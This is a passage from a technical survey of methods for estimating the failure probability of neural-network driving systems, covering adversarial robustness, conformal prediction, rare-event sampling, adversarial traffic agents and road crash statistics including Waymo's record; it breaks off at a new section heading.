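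With variational inference, this rule raised the estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90, each with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions the car scored 1.00 and never asked for help, so the improvement did not come from stopping everywhere. However, a run counts as safe if the car stops and hands over control, so 0.90 measures how often the car avoided a collision rather than how often it completed the drive. Michelmore and colleagues also chose the thresholds after seeing uncertainty rise as the car approached the obstacle in earlier runs. An independent test would use obstacles and roads that were not used to choose the thresholds.

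In an earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) found significant changes in mutual information up to five seconds before a crash, though they called the results preliminary. They ran each image through the network 128 times, which a desktop computer could do for six frames a second. By the Chernoff rule, 128 samples guarantee a probability estimate only to within 0.12, which is more than the gap between the later study's thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6. Guaranteeing an estimate to within 0.05 takes 738 samples per frame.

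### What the guarantee covers

The margin of 0.05 covers only sampling error, so another set of runs from the same simulator, scenario and weather conditions would probably give a similar result. It doesn't cover differences between CARLA and a real road, or weather that the tester left out. These experiments did not include disturbances chosen to make the car fail.

The estimate also applies only to the controller that was tested. Michelmore and colleagues warn against estimating safety from recordings of another controller's driving, because what a car sees depends on its earlier decisions, and the new controller might rarely reach the recorded situations. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how the people and vehicles around a car change their behaviour when its controller becomes more cautious, so a software update can alter the operating distribution even if the roads and weather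 stay the same.

### Random noise and a chosen direction

Random sampling finds failures in proportion to their probability, and a failure that an attacker can cause at will may have almost none. In a linear score, as already shown, chosen shifts add up while random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. For perturbations of equal Euclidean length, the gap depends on their direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has d = 150,528 inputs. If the score is w·x, a perturbation δ of Euclidean length ε changes it by

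w·δ = ε ‖w‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between δ and the weights w. An attacker who knows the weights sets φ to zero and moves the score by the full ε‖w‖.

For a random direction, consider d axes at right angles to one another, with the first pointing along w. The squared cosines of the angles between δ and these axes add up to 1. A random direction favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. The typical size of cos φ is therefore

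1/√150,528 ≈ 1/388

Random noise typically moves the score about 388 times less than an aligned perturbation of the same length.

Suppose an aligned perturbation of length 1 is just enough to change the decision. Random noise ten times as long typically moves the score by 2.6 per cent of the amount needed, and the chance that a single draw changes the decision is below 10^−300. A tester could therefore run random trials for the rest of the century without finding a failure that an attacker could calculate in a fraction of a second.

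*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that the factor is proportional to √d for linear classifiers. It also gave an example of a classifier that is perfectly accurate but easily fooled. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort every image correctly by brightness alone, but a barely visible change in brightness reverses its answer.

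Neural networks are not linear, so Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) to classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also studied attackers who can choose the best perturbation only within m randomly selected directions. Such an attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest harmful one. If the attacker controls 1 per cent of the directions, this factor is only 10. A mostly random disturbance can therefore be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

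They checked this formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 random images for each. On average, the measured lengths were within 10 per cent of the prediction, even when the attacker controlled only one direction in a hundred. The theorem gives looser limits for purely random noise, where m = 1, so 388 is a typical factor for a real network, not an exact one.

### The case for probabilistic robustness

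The same calculation supports the opposite conclusion for disturbances that nobody chooses, such as dust and sensor noise. If nearly all small changes to an image are harmless, a network with known adversarial examples may still perform well under these disturbances. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, agree with Zhao that probabilistic robustness is more practical for many applications, because it measures the residual risk from adversarial examples instead of requiring that none exist.

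They report probabilistic robustness for a whole test set both as the average chance that a correctly classified image keeps its label under random perturbation and as the share of those images that keep their label in at least a stated fraction of perturbations. The average can obscure images that are less robust. For a standard classifier of small photographs, the average was 97.64 per cent, but only 89.82 per cent of the correctly classified images kept their label in at least 99 per cent of perturbations.

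Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 models. The table shows some of the results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise was uniform and limited to 0.03 per colour value. The noise column covers only images the network classified correctly before noise was added, while the attack columns cover all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise | Correct under 20-step gradient attack | Correct under Carlini–Wagner attack |
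|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| On the worst random samples | 89.91% | 98.67% | 33.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 49.46% | 49.18% |

The first two rows show that a noise test reveals little about resistance to attacks. Training with random noise improved the noise score but left the network almost defenceless against attacks. Adversarial training improved both the noise score and resistance to attacks, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

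*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, which shares two authors with *PRBench*, nevertheless proposes one in 2026. It generates several adversarial examples for each training image and weights each in proportion to e^(−cL), where L is the example's loss and c is a positive constant, so examples with higher losses count less. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 receive 88 and 12 per cent of the weight, whereas ordinary adversarial training would count them equally. The paper reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. This weighting is sensible if disturbances are random, but an attacker would look for the high-loss examples that it gives less weight.

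The result depends on the noise distribution, which is difficult to choose. At a stated noise size of 0.1, the standard network in *PRBench* kept 61.65 per cent of its labels under uniform noise, but only 44.2 per cent under Gaussian noise and 43.24 per cent under Laplace noise, which has more large values. *PRBench* uses general image collections, such as handwritten digits and small photographs, so its noise does not model conditions such as rain on a windscreen. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown.

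Whether chance or attack matters more for a car depends on how often attacks happen. If a share a of runs includes an attack, the overall failure probability is

(1 − a) × p(chance) + a × p(attack)

Suppose a car fails by chance in one run in a million, and fails in half of the runs in which it is attacked. Attacks then cause as many failures as chance does if they occur in only one run in 500,000. A tester can estimate both failure probabilities by experiment, but not how often attacks occur. Past attack rates are a poor guide because attacks may become more common once someone publishes a working method. If a car very rarely fails by chance, even rare attacks can cause most of its failures, which weakens the argument for testing probabilistic robustness alone.

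### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction attaches to each prediction an interval or a set of labels that is guaranteed to include the true value with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the tester measures the size of its errors on 999 calibration frames. For 90 per cent coverage, the tester extends the interval on both sides of each new estimate by the 900th smallest error. If the new frame comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the interval includes the true distance at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds for any network, although an inaccurate one gets wide intervals. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration frames and the new frame would not change their joint probability.

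An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a frame because its error is large, so that error is no longer equally likely to take every place in the ranking. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, show that imperceptible perturbations can cut coverage drastically. Standard gradient attacks are enough to do this, according to earlier work cited in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025). *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can also leave the right answer in the set but make the set too large to be useful. For example, a predicted distance of 5 to 80 m to the vehicle ahead is too wide a range for deciding whether to brake.

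Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, notes that safety guarantees for a planner based on conformal prediction no longer hold when traffic density, visibility or social norms differ from those in the calibration data.

One repair is to widen the prediction set until it covers every perturbation within a budget, using a neural-network verifier or randomised smoothing. Earlier smoothing methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to keep the sets small. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10, partly by turning each copy's score into a yes-or-no result, which let them use the exact binomial limits. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the calibration data as well as the test data. If the two attacks have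 the same strength, the data are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds. However, they used the one-step gradient method for both, and the attacks would no longer match if an attacker used a stronger method.

### Putting an attacker into the test

A tester can treat an attack as part of the system in a random test. The tester fixes the attack's method, budget, access to the network, number of steps and number of restarts, then draws scenarios from the operating distribution and runs the attack once in each. Each run either breaks the safety condition or doesn't, so the exact binomial interval applies. The closed-loop study by Sahu and colleagues used only one CARLA route, but it would have supported such an interval if it had drawn many routes at random.

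If the car crashes in 12 of 100 attacked scenarios, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for this attack's success rate is 6.4 to 20 per cent. A different attack may succeed far more often. In the *PRBench* table, for example, the network trained on the worst random samples kept 33.45 per cent accuracy under one attack and 0 per cent under another.

The lower limit of the interval also applies to the share of all scenarios in which some perturbation within the budget causes a crash, because each of the 12 crashes proves that a harmful perturbation exists in that scenario. The upper limit does not apply to this share, because the attack may have missed harmful perturbations in the other 88 scenarios. If a verifier can prove that no perturbation within the budget causes a crash in 70 of the scenarios, at most 30 of the 100 are vulnerable, so the true number in the sample is between 12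 and 30.

A tester who wants to measure how often a particular attacker succeeds has to tune the attack on separate scenarios and leave it unchanged during the test, since tuning on the test scenarios would inflate the success rate. If the goal is instead to show how many scenarios are vulnerable at all, the tester may try any number of methods on each one.

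## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

If a car fails with probability p in each of n independent runs, the tester can expect np failures, give or take about √(np). As a fraction of p, the estimate's standard error is therefore about

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

Reducing the relative standard error to 10 per cent takes 100 expected failures, or 100/p runs, where p is the failure probability. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million runs. The 380 million runs mentioned earlier meet a stricter requirement, that the relative error be at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

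Nearly all of those runs are uneventful, and methods that direct testing towards failures can avoid many of them. These methods need a simulator, or a test track with simulated traffic, because the tester has to control otherwise random events.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a substitute distribution in which failures are common, and counts each failure as a fraction of one. Let f(x) be the probability density of scenario x in the operating distribution, and g(x) its density in the substitute. The failure probability is the integral of f over all scenarios that fail, and multiplying and dividing by g doesn't change it:

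p = ∫ f(x) dx = ∫ [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The second integral is an average over draws from g. The tester therefore draws n scenarios from g, gives each failure the weight f(x)/g(x) and each safe run zero, and averages the weights. A failure that g makes a thousand times as likely as f does counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the result is right on average provided that g can produce every failure that f can.

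Suppose a single disturbance follows the standard normal distribution and the car fails whenever it exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 350 million draws for a 10 per cent error. If the tester instead draws from a normal distribution centred on 5, the weight of a failure at x is

f(x)/g(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A draw of 4.2 is safe and counts as zero. A draw of 5.1 counts as 0.0000023 of a failure, and one of 6.0 as 0.000000025. About half the draws are failures, and the variance of each draw's contribution is 5.7 times p². Reaching the same 10 per cent error therefore takes about 5.7/0.1², or 570, draws.

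An ideal substitute would produce only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so one run would give the exact answer. Building that sampler requires already knowing p, so the methods below try to approximate the sampler.

### When the sampler misses a failure region

Now suppose the car also fails when the disturbance is below −5, which doubles the true failure probability to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. The sampler centred on 5 produces a value below −5 about once in 10²³ draws, so in practice the tester never sees one. The 570 draws still give an estimate near 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with a stated error of 10 per cent.

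The formula is still correct on average, because a draw at −5 would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶. But the tester would need about 10²⁵ draws to get the real error down to 10 per cent, whereas plain sampling needs 174 million. Running the sampler a million times longer would shrink the stated error to 0.01 per cent but leave the estimate at the same wrong number.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result that also covers cases where the missed region is the more probable one. If failures on the negative side began at −4 instead of −5, the sampler would miss more than 99 per cent of the failure probability, yet its estimated error would still be small. A car can easily have separate failure regions, such as one where the vehicle ahead brakes hard and another where a vehicle cuts in from the side.

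A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the samples around 5 and half around −5, and use the average of the two densities as g. About 570 draws are then enough again. Taking a tenth of the draws from the operating distribution gives partial protection against regions that nobody knows about. This makes g at least f/10 everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. It helps with fairly common failures, but a missed region with a probability of one in a million would still appear only about once in ten million draws.

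### Bounding the probability from above

Arief and colleagues' remedy, deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation (Deep-PrAE), estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. It relies on orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that making a failing scenario more extreme in any respect never makes it safe.

Suppose two numbers describe a scenario: how hard the car ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. If the car survives a test with braking at 3 and slipperiness at 2, the condition implies that it survives every scenario with less of both. Each safe run therefore rules out failures in a rectangle of scenarios, and the tester treats everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure. This remaining region contains all the real failures and some safe scenarios, so its probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

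To estimate that probability, the tester needs the region's dominating points, the most probable scenarios in its different parts. The rectangles have a jagged boundary with far too many of these points, so Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures along a smoother one. It then shifts the smoother boundary until everything on its safe side lies within the cleared rectangles. An optimiser finds the dominating points, and the tester samples around all of them. A similar construction inside the failure region gives a lower bound.

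In a test with two variables and two dominating points, a sampler based on a single normal distribution gave about half the true probability, usually with a stated error below 5 per cent. Multilevel splitting, described below, gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. The Deep-PrAE bounds enclosed the true value, even for probabilities near 10⁻²⁴.

Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another for a minute, with 15 random changes in the lead car's acceleration. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the rectangles alone. But the following car used a fixed formula to keep its distance, so the experiment did not test a learned driving controller.

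The method requires a known input distribution that the tester can alter. The original guarantee assumed normally distributed inputs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extended it to other distributions in which extreme values are similarly rare. Monotonicity is the harder condition for a neural network to meet. A detector might find an obstacle at 20 m and at 30 m but miss it at 25 m, and the method would then wrongly treat 25 m as safe because the run at 20 m was safe. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such systems.

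### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It dates from 1951, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. The tester needs a danger score that rises as a scenario gets closer to failure and reaches zero when it fails. For one image, the scenario is a random perturbation within a per-pixel limit. The score is the network's highest value for a wrong label minus its value for the original label. The tester

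1. draws N perturbations at random and computes their scores;
2. keeps the most dangerous tenth and takes the lowest score among them as the new level;
3. copies the survivors at random until there are N again;
4. gives each copy many small random changes, rejecting any that would take it below the level or outside the perturbation budget;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the copies fail;
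6. multiplies the fractions together.

If five rounds each keep a tenth and 40 per cent of the copies then fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. Without the random changes in step 4, the copies would be duplicates of a few survivors.

The number of network evaluations grows with the number of rounds, which rises by only one each time the probability falls tenfold. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies with 1,000 changes each, or 10 million evaluations per round. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ this way takes about 100 million evaluations, compared with a trillion for plain sampling at 10 per cent error. For a probability of 10⁻⁵, plain sampling needs only 10 million evaluations, fewer than their method.

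The first test of the method used a small network that takes six numbers describing two cars' trajectories and predicts whether the cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already determined whether each of 500 properties of this network could fail, and 172 could. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion samples and about three minutes per property.

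The image experiments used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with networks of up to about two million parameters. The splitting estimates closely matched those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. Larger images needed more random changes per round to reach the same accuracy. Another experiment followed a digit classifier while it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its resistance to changes of 0.2 improved, but its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. Testers should therefore measure robustness at several perturbation sizes, including some not used in training.

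If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the tester has to stop and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Webb and colleagues point out that this result is only statistical, and that the method may not suit a setting with a real adversary. The result for one image also gives no information about the next image the car will see.

Applying splitting to a whole drive requires a score that shows early on that a failure is approaching. The smallest gap to another vehicle works for gradual failures, such as braking slightly too late. But if the detector misses a pedestrian only at one particular sun angle, the gap may be large in all the neighbouring scenarios, and step 2 will discard them before any copy reaches the failure.

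### The cross-entropy method on a simulated highway

The cross-entropy method learns a substitute distribution for importance sampling. The tester starts with the operating distribution, runs a batch of simulations and selects the most dangerous, for example the top 1 per cent. The tester then adjusts the sampler to make such scenarios more likely, using the weights f/g so that likelier scenarios count for more than improbable ones. After several rounds, the tester fixes the sampler, draws a new set of runs and calculates the weighted estimate.

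*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used it to test a complete driving system. The simulation covered about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California and included six vehicles. An end-to-end network drove the vehicle under test, turning rendered camera images and lidar readings into driving commands. The other five were driven by networks trained to imitate human drivers recorded on the same highway. Each run drew at random the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 network weights that determined how the surrounding drivers behaved.

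The measure of danger was the shortest time to collision during a run. The learned sampler generated traffic that boxed the car in, with the vehicles behind it driving about 20 per cent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000 for the camera-based system, with standard errors. Each estimate used 50,000 runs.

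| Time to collision at or below | Cross-entropy | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

All four cross-entropy estimates are lower than the plain ones. At 0.24 s the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. The rows share many of the same runs, so they are not independent, and chance may explain the gap. But a sampler that missed part of the failure region would produce the same pattern, and this is a real possibility because the learned starting conditions varied only half as much as the original ones. O'Kelly and colleagues regard the cross-entropy estimates as better calibrated, but 50,000 runs are too few to determine whether they are.

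The speed-up also leaves out the simulations needed to learn the sampler. For a simpler controller based on lidar, learning the sampler took 500,000 simulations and the estimate took another 100,000. At the rarest threshold, the standard error was 8.9 per million. Using 600,000 plain runs instead would have given about 4.5 per million, by the formula at the start of this section. Learning a sampler becomes worthwhile when failures are much rarer than this, or when the tester can reuse the sampler. Reuse carries a risk, because a new version of the software may fail in scenarios that the old sampler seldom generates.

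### Searching for crashes and estimating their probability

Some methods use a learning algorithm only to find crashes. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to a simulated car in 2018, looks for the most likely collision by controlling pedestrians and sensor noise. The failure probability includes every possible collision, so it is not the same as the likelihood of that one collision.

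In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden criticise adaptive stress testing because most of the crashes it found were the pedestrians' fault. In their own 2020 study, a learned adversary drove the car in front of the one under test. They limited the lead car to plausible speeds and accelerations and rewarded the adversary for reducing the time gap between the cars. They tested two networks that each tried to keep a two-second gap, one trained to imitate another driver and the other by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

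In earlier ten-hour tests with ordinary and emergency manoeuvres, neither network had crashed. The imitation network had looked safer, with a minimum gap of 1.7 seconds compared with the other network's 1.1. Against the adversary, the imitation network crashed in 11,227 of 50,000 episodes, while the other crashed in 16 of 50,000. The adversarial episodes revealed that the imitation network kept accelerating to close a large gap even when the car ahead was already slowing.

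Each training run tended to converge on one way of causing crashes, which varied between runs, so a tester should repeat the search several times. The crash counts also depend on how long the adversary trains. The imitation network's 22 per cent crash rate is therefore evidence of a weakness, but it isn't an estimate of how often the network would crash behind ordinary drivers.

To turn such a search into an estimate, the tester has to record how likely each of the adversary's actions was, both for the adversary and for an ordinary driver. For each action, the tester divides the ordinary driver's probability by the adversary's, and the product of these ratios is the weight of the episode. The adversary must also have some chance of taking every action that could lead to a crash in ordinary traffic.

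These products become extreme over a long drive. One of Kuutti and colleagues' five-minute episodes contains 7,500 decisions. If the adversary makes each chosen action 1 per cent more likely than an ordinary driver would, the episode's weight is 1.01^(−7,500), or about 4 × 10⁻³³. Nearly all episodes then contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few with much larger weights.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trains an adversary that keeps its weights and updates its probability estimate after every step. In a small grid world where an agent failed about 0.4 per cent of the time, the method needed 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The method limits how far the adversary can reduce an action's probability, which keeps each step's weight bounded.

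### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid most of the extreme weights by rarely altering how the surrounding vehicles drive (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). These vehicles behave like recorded human drivers, except that a neural network occasionally makes one perform a dangerous manoeuvre. When the network leaves normal behaviour unchanged, the ratio is 1 and the weight stays the same.

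Training this network is difficult because dangerous events are very rare in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the moments when a crash is impossible and train only on the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The reward penalises crashes that carry large weights, since these make the final estimate unstable. They also had to collect the training data with a separate, fixed driving policy, because the test underestimated the crash rate when the adversary learned from its own changing behaviour.

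On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32 per cent of runs with the adversary, compared with 0.000016 per cent in normal traffic. Crashes with the adversary therefore had to be given an average weight of about one twenty-thousandth. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, the method needed about 91,000 runs on average, while plain sampling needed 190 million. On a simulated German roundabout, the method needed about 3,800 runs and plain sampling 8.9 million. As in the cross-entropy study, these figures don't include training.

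The strongest evidence for the method is a direct comparison with 234 million plain simulations, whose crash rates matched the method's weighted rates within the precision of the tests. At the measured crash rate, however, the plain simulations contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the total rate to within roughly 16 per cent but the rate for each type of crash only loosely.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln running Autoware among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The tests included the car's own steering and brakes, but they are weak evidence about its perception because the virtual vehicles came from SUMO, a traffic simulator that doesn't produce camera images.

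Later work has also focused on traffic. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Rare Events*, generate other vehicles' manoeuvres with a normalizing flow, a network that can also calculate each sample's exact density, which is needed to compute the weights. In a car-following test, the method reduced the number of runs by 86.1 per cent, or about a factor of seven. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures, which is the search half of Feng and colleagues' claim.

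The same weights could work with a simulator that uses a generative network to produce sensor data. The network turns random numbers into an image, so the tester can draw those numbers from a substitute distribution and weight each failure by the ratio of the original density to the substitute density. This would estimate the failure probability for images that the generator produces, which may omit the glare or dirt that causes failures on the road.

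### Checking the simulator against the road

A precise estimate can still be wrong if the simulated traffic is wrong. In the example with a threshold of 5, the failure probability is nearly ten times as high if the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. O'Kelly and colleagues stress that their estimate is meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate, and their recordings of human drivers could not capture how people behave around a self-driving car. A tester can at least measure how sensitive the estimate is to the traffic model without new simulations, by recalculating the weights with a different f, as long as the original sampler covered the failures that matter under the new distribution.

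Simulated images add another source of error. O'Kelly and colleagues show a photograph of the highway beside a rendered version, but two images that look alike to a person can produce different outputs from a network. The tester should therefore compare the outputs, for example by recording real drives, rebuilding the scenes in the simulator with the same positions and lighting, and running the network on both. For a detector, the comparison should cover the miss rate at each distance and the streaks of misses. For a steering network, it should cover the error in the command and whether successive errors push the car in the same direction.

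If the images don't match well enough, the tester can leave them out and add perception errors taken from real camera recordings to the simulation, as Wang and colleagues did with their filmed stop signs. But the tester has to reproduce how the errors depend on distance, light and previous frames, and the recordings must include the rare conditions in which perception fails.

The tester can also restage simulated runs on a track, with foam targets in place of other vehicles. Suppose the simulated failure probability is p. If a share a of the simulated failures would also happen on the road, and a share b of the simulated safe runs would fail there, then

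real failure probability = p × a + (1 − p) × b

To estimate a, the tester restages failures chosen in proportion to their weights. If 30 out of 50 fail again, a is about 60 per cent. Estimating b is much harder. Even if 300 randomly chosen safe runs all pass on the track, b could still be as high as 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times a simulated failure probability of one in a million.

A small omission from the simulator can make b matter. If glare from a low sun dazzles the camera in one run in 10,000, and the car fails in a tenth of those runs, the glare adds one failure per 100,000 runs, ten times the simulated probability. Importance sampling can't find these failures in a simulator that doesn't reproduce the glare, so the tester has to look for them with a real camera facing a low sun.

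## What accident-free road miles can show

Road tests include real glare, dirt and other drivers, which a simulator might omit. But fatal crashes are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

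### Deriving the 275 million miles

They treat each mile as a trial that ends in a death with probability F, so the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. This is the zero-failure bound again, with miles in place of runs. Setting the chance to 0.05 and F to the human rate gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises. Let m be the number of deaths expected over the whole distance at the human rate. The chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which equals 0.05 when m is 4.74, so

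n = 4.74 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 435 million miles

The tester has to choose between these two targets before the test begins. If the tester plans on 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after a death, a car that is only as safe as a human driver has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

A car with half the human fatality rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of meeting the first target, 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that proving a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of success, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Testing for more common outcomes takes much less driving. Showing that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers do (77 per 100 million miles) takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

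### Counting what was known beforehand

Companies test driverless cars extensively before letting them carry passengers, but the calculation above leaves out this testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a full probability distribution over the car's possible fatality rates, which is hard to justify in detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs about the rate, and the analysis uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

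Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the fatality rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most p. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The table uses the human rate for p and a tenth of it for ε.

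| Belief beforehand that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 524 million |
| 50 per cent | 300 million |
| 80 per cent | 159 million |
| 90 per cent | 76 million |
| 95 per cent | none |

A strong belief cuts the requirement by almost three-quarters, while a weak one raises it above Kalra and Paddock's. Their 95 per cent limits how often a bad car would pass, whereas this one is a degree of belief about one car. The requirement also depends on ε. It rises from 76 million miles to 137 million if the assessor is 90 per cent sure only that the rate is at most half the human rate.

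A single death sharply lowers the assessor's confidence. The assessor must also state the lowest death rate they consider believable, because a car with a rate near zero would almost never have produced that death. If that lowest rate is a hundredth of the human one, an assessor who started at 90 per cent confidence and would have reached 95 per cent after 76 million clean miles falls to 17 per cent if one person died in those miles.

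*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method and found substantial advantages if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. This condition is hard to meet, because expectations about deaths on real roads have to allow for everything the simulator may have left out. A researcher whose team revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with this approach wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

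### The crash record so far

Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars in the United States that publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary of this research, its cars had crashes that injured pedestrians 92 per cent less often than human drivers did, and injury crashes at intersections 96 per cent less often.

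Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, checked such claims with a different method. They read the crash reports that operators must file with the federal road-safety agency and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash count. In 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they found 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles.

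| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Waymo car is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

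The first three results are clear, but the intervals in the last three rows all include 1, so those differences could be due to chance.

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where the human benchmark predicts 93, and 9 that injured a cyclist, where it predicts 65. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the published percentages imply about 3, compared with a predicted 58. Although 3 is a small count, the upper end of its 95 per cent interval is only about 15 per cent of the benchmark. The mileage is therefore enough to compare Waymo with the human benchmark on injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries across all the cities combined, but not yet on some narrower groups, such as head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed (9, compared with a predicted 13).

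Waymo's 271 million miles are also not enough to assess deaths, as Waymo itself says. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but the human rate predicts only 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet with that rate would have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the same rate predicts about six fatal crashes, and only a count of none or one would be significantly lower. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately from those with serious injuries, so its mileage can't be compared with the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although the two distances are nearly equal.

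### How much depends on the benchmark

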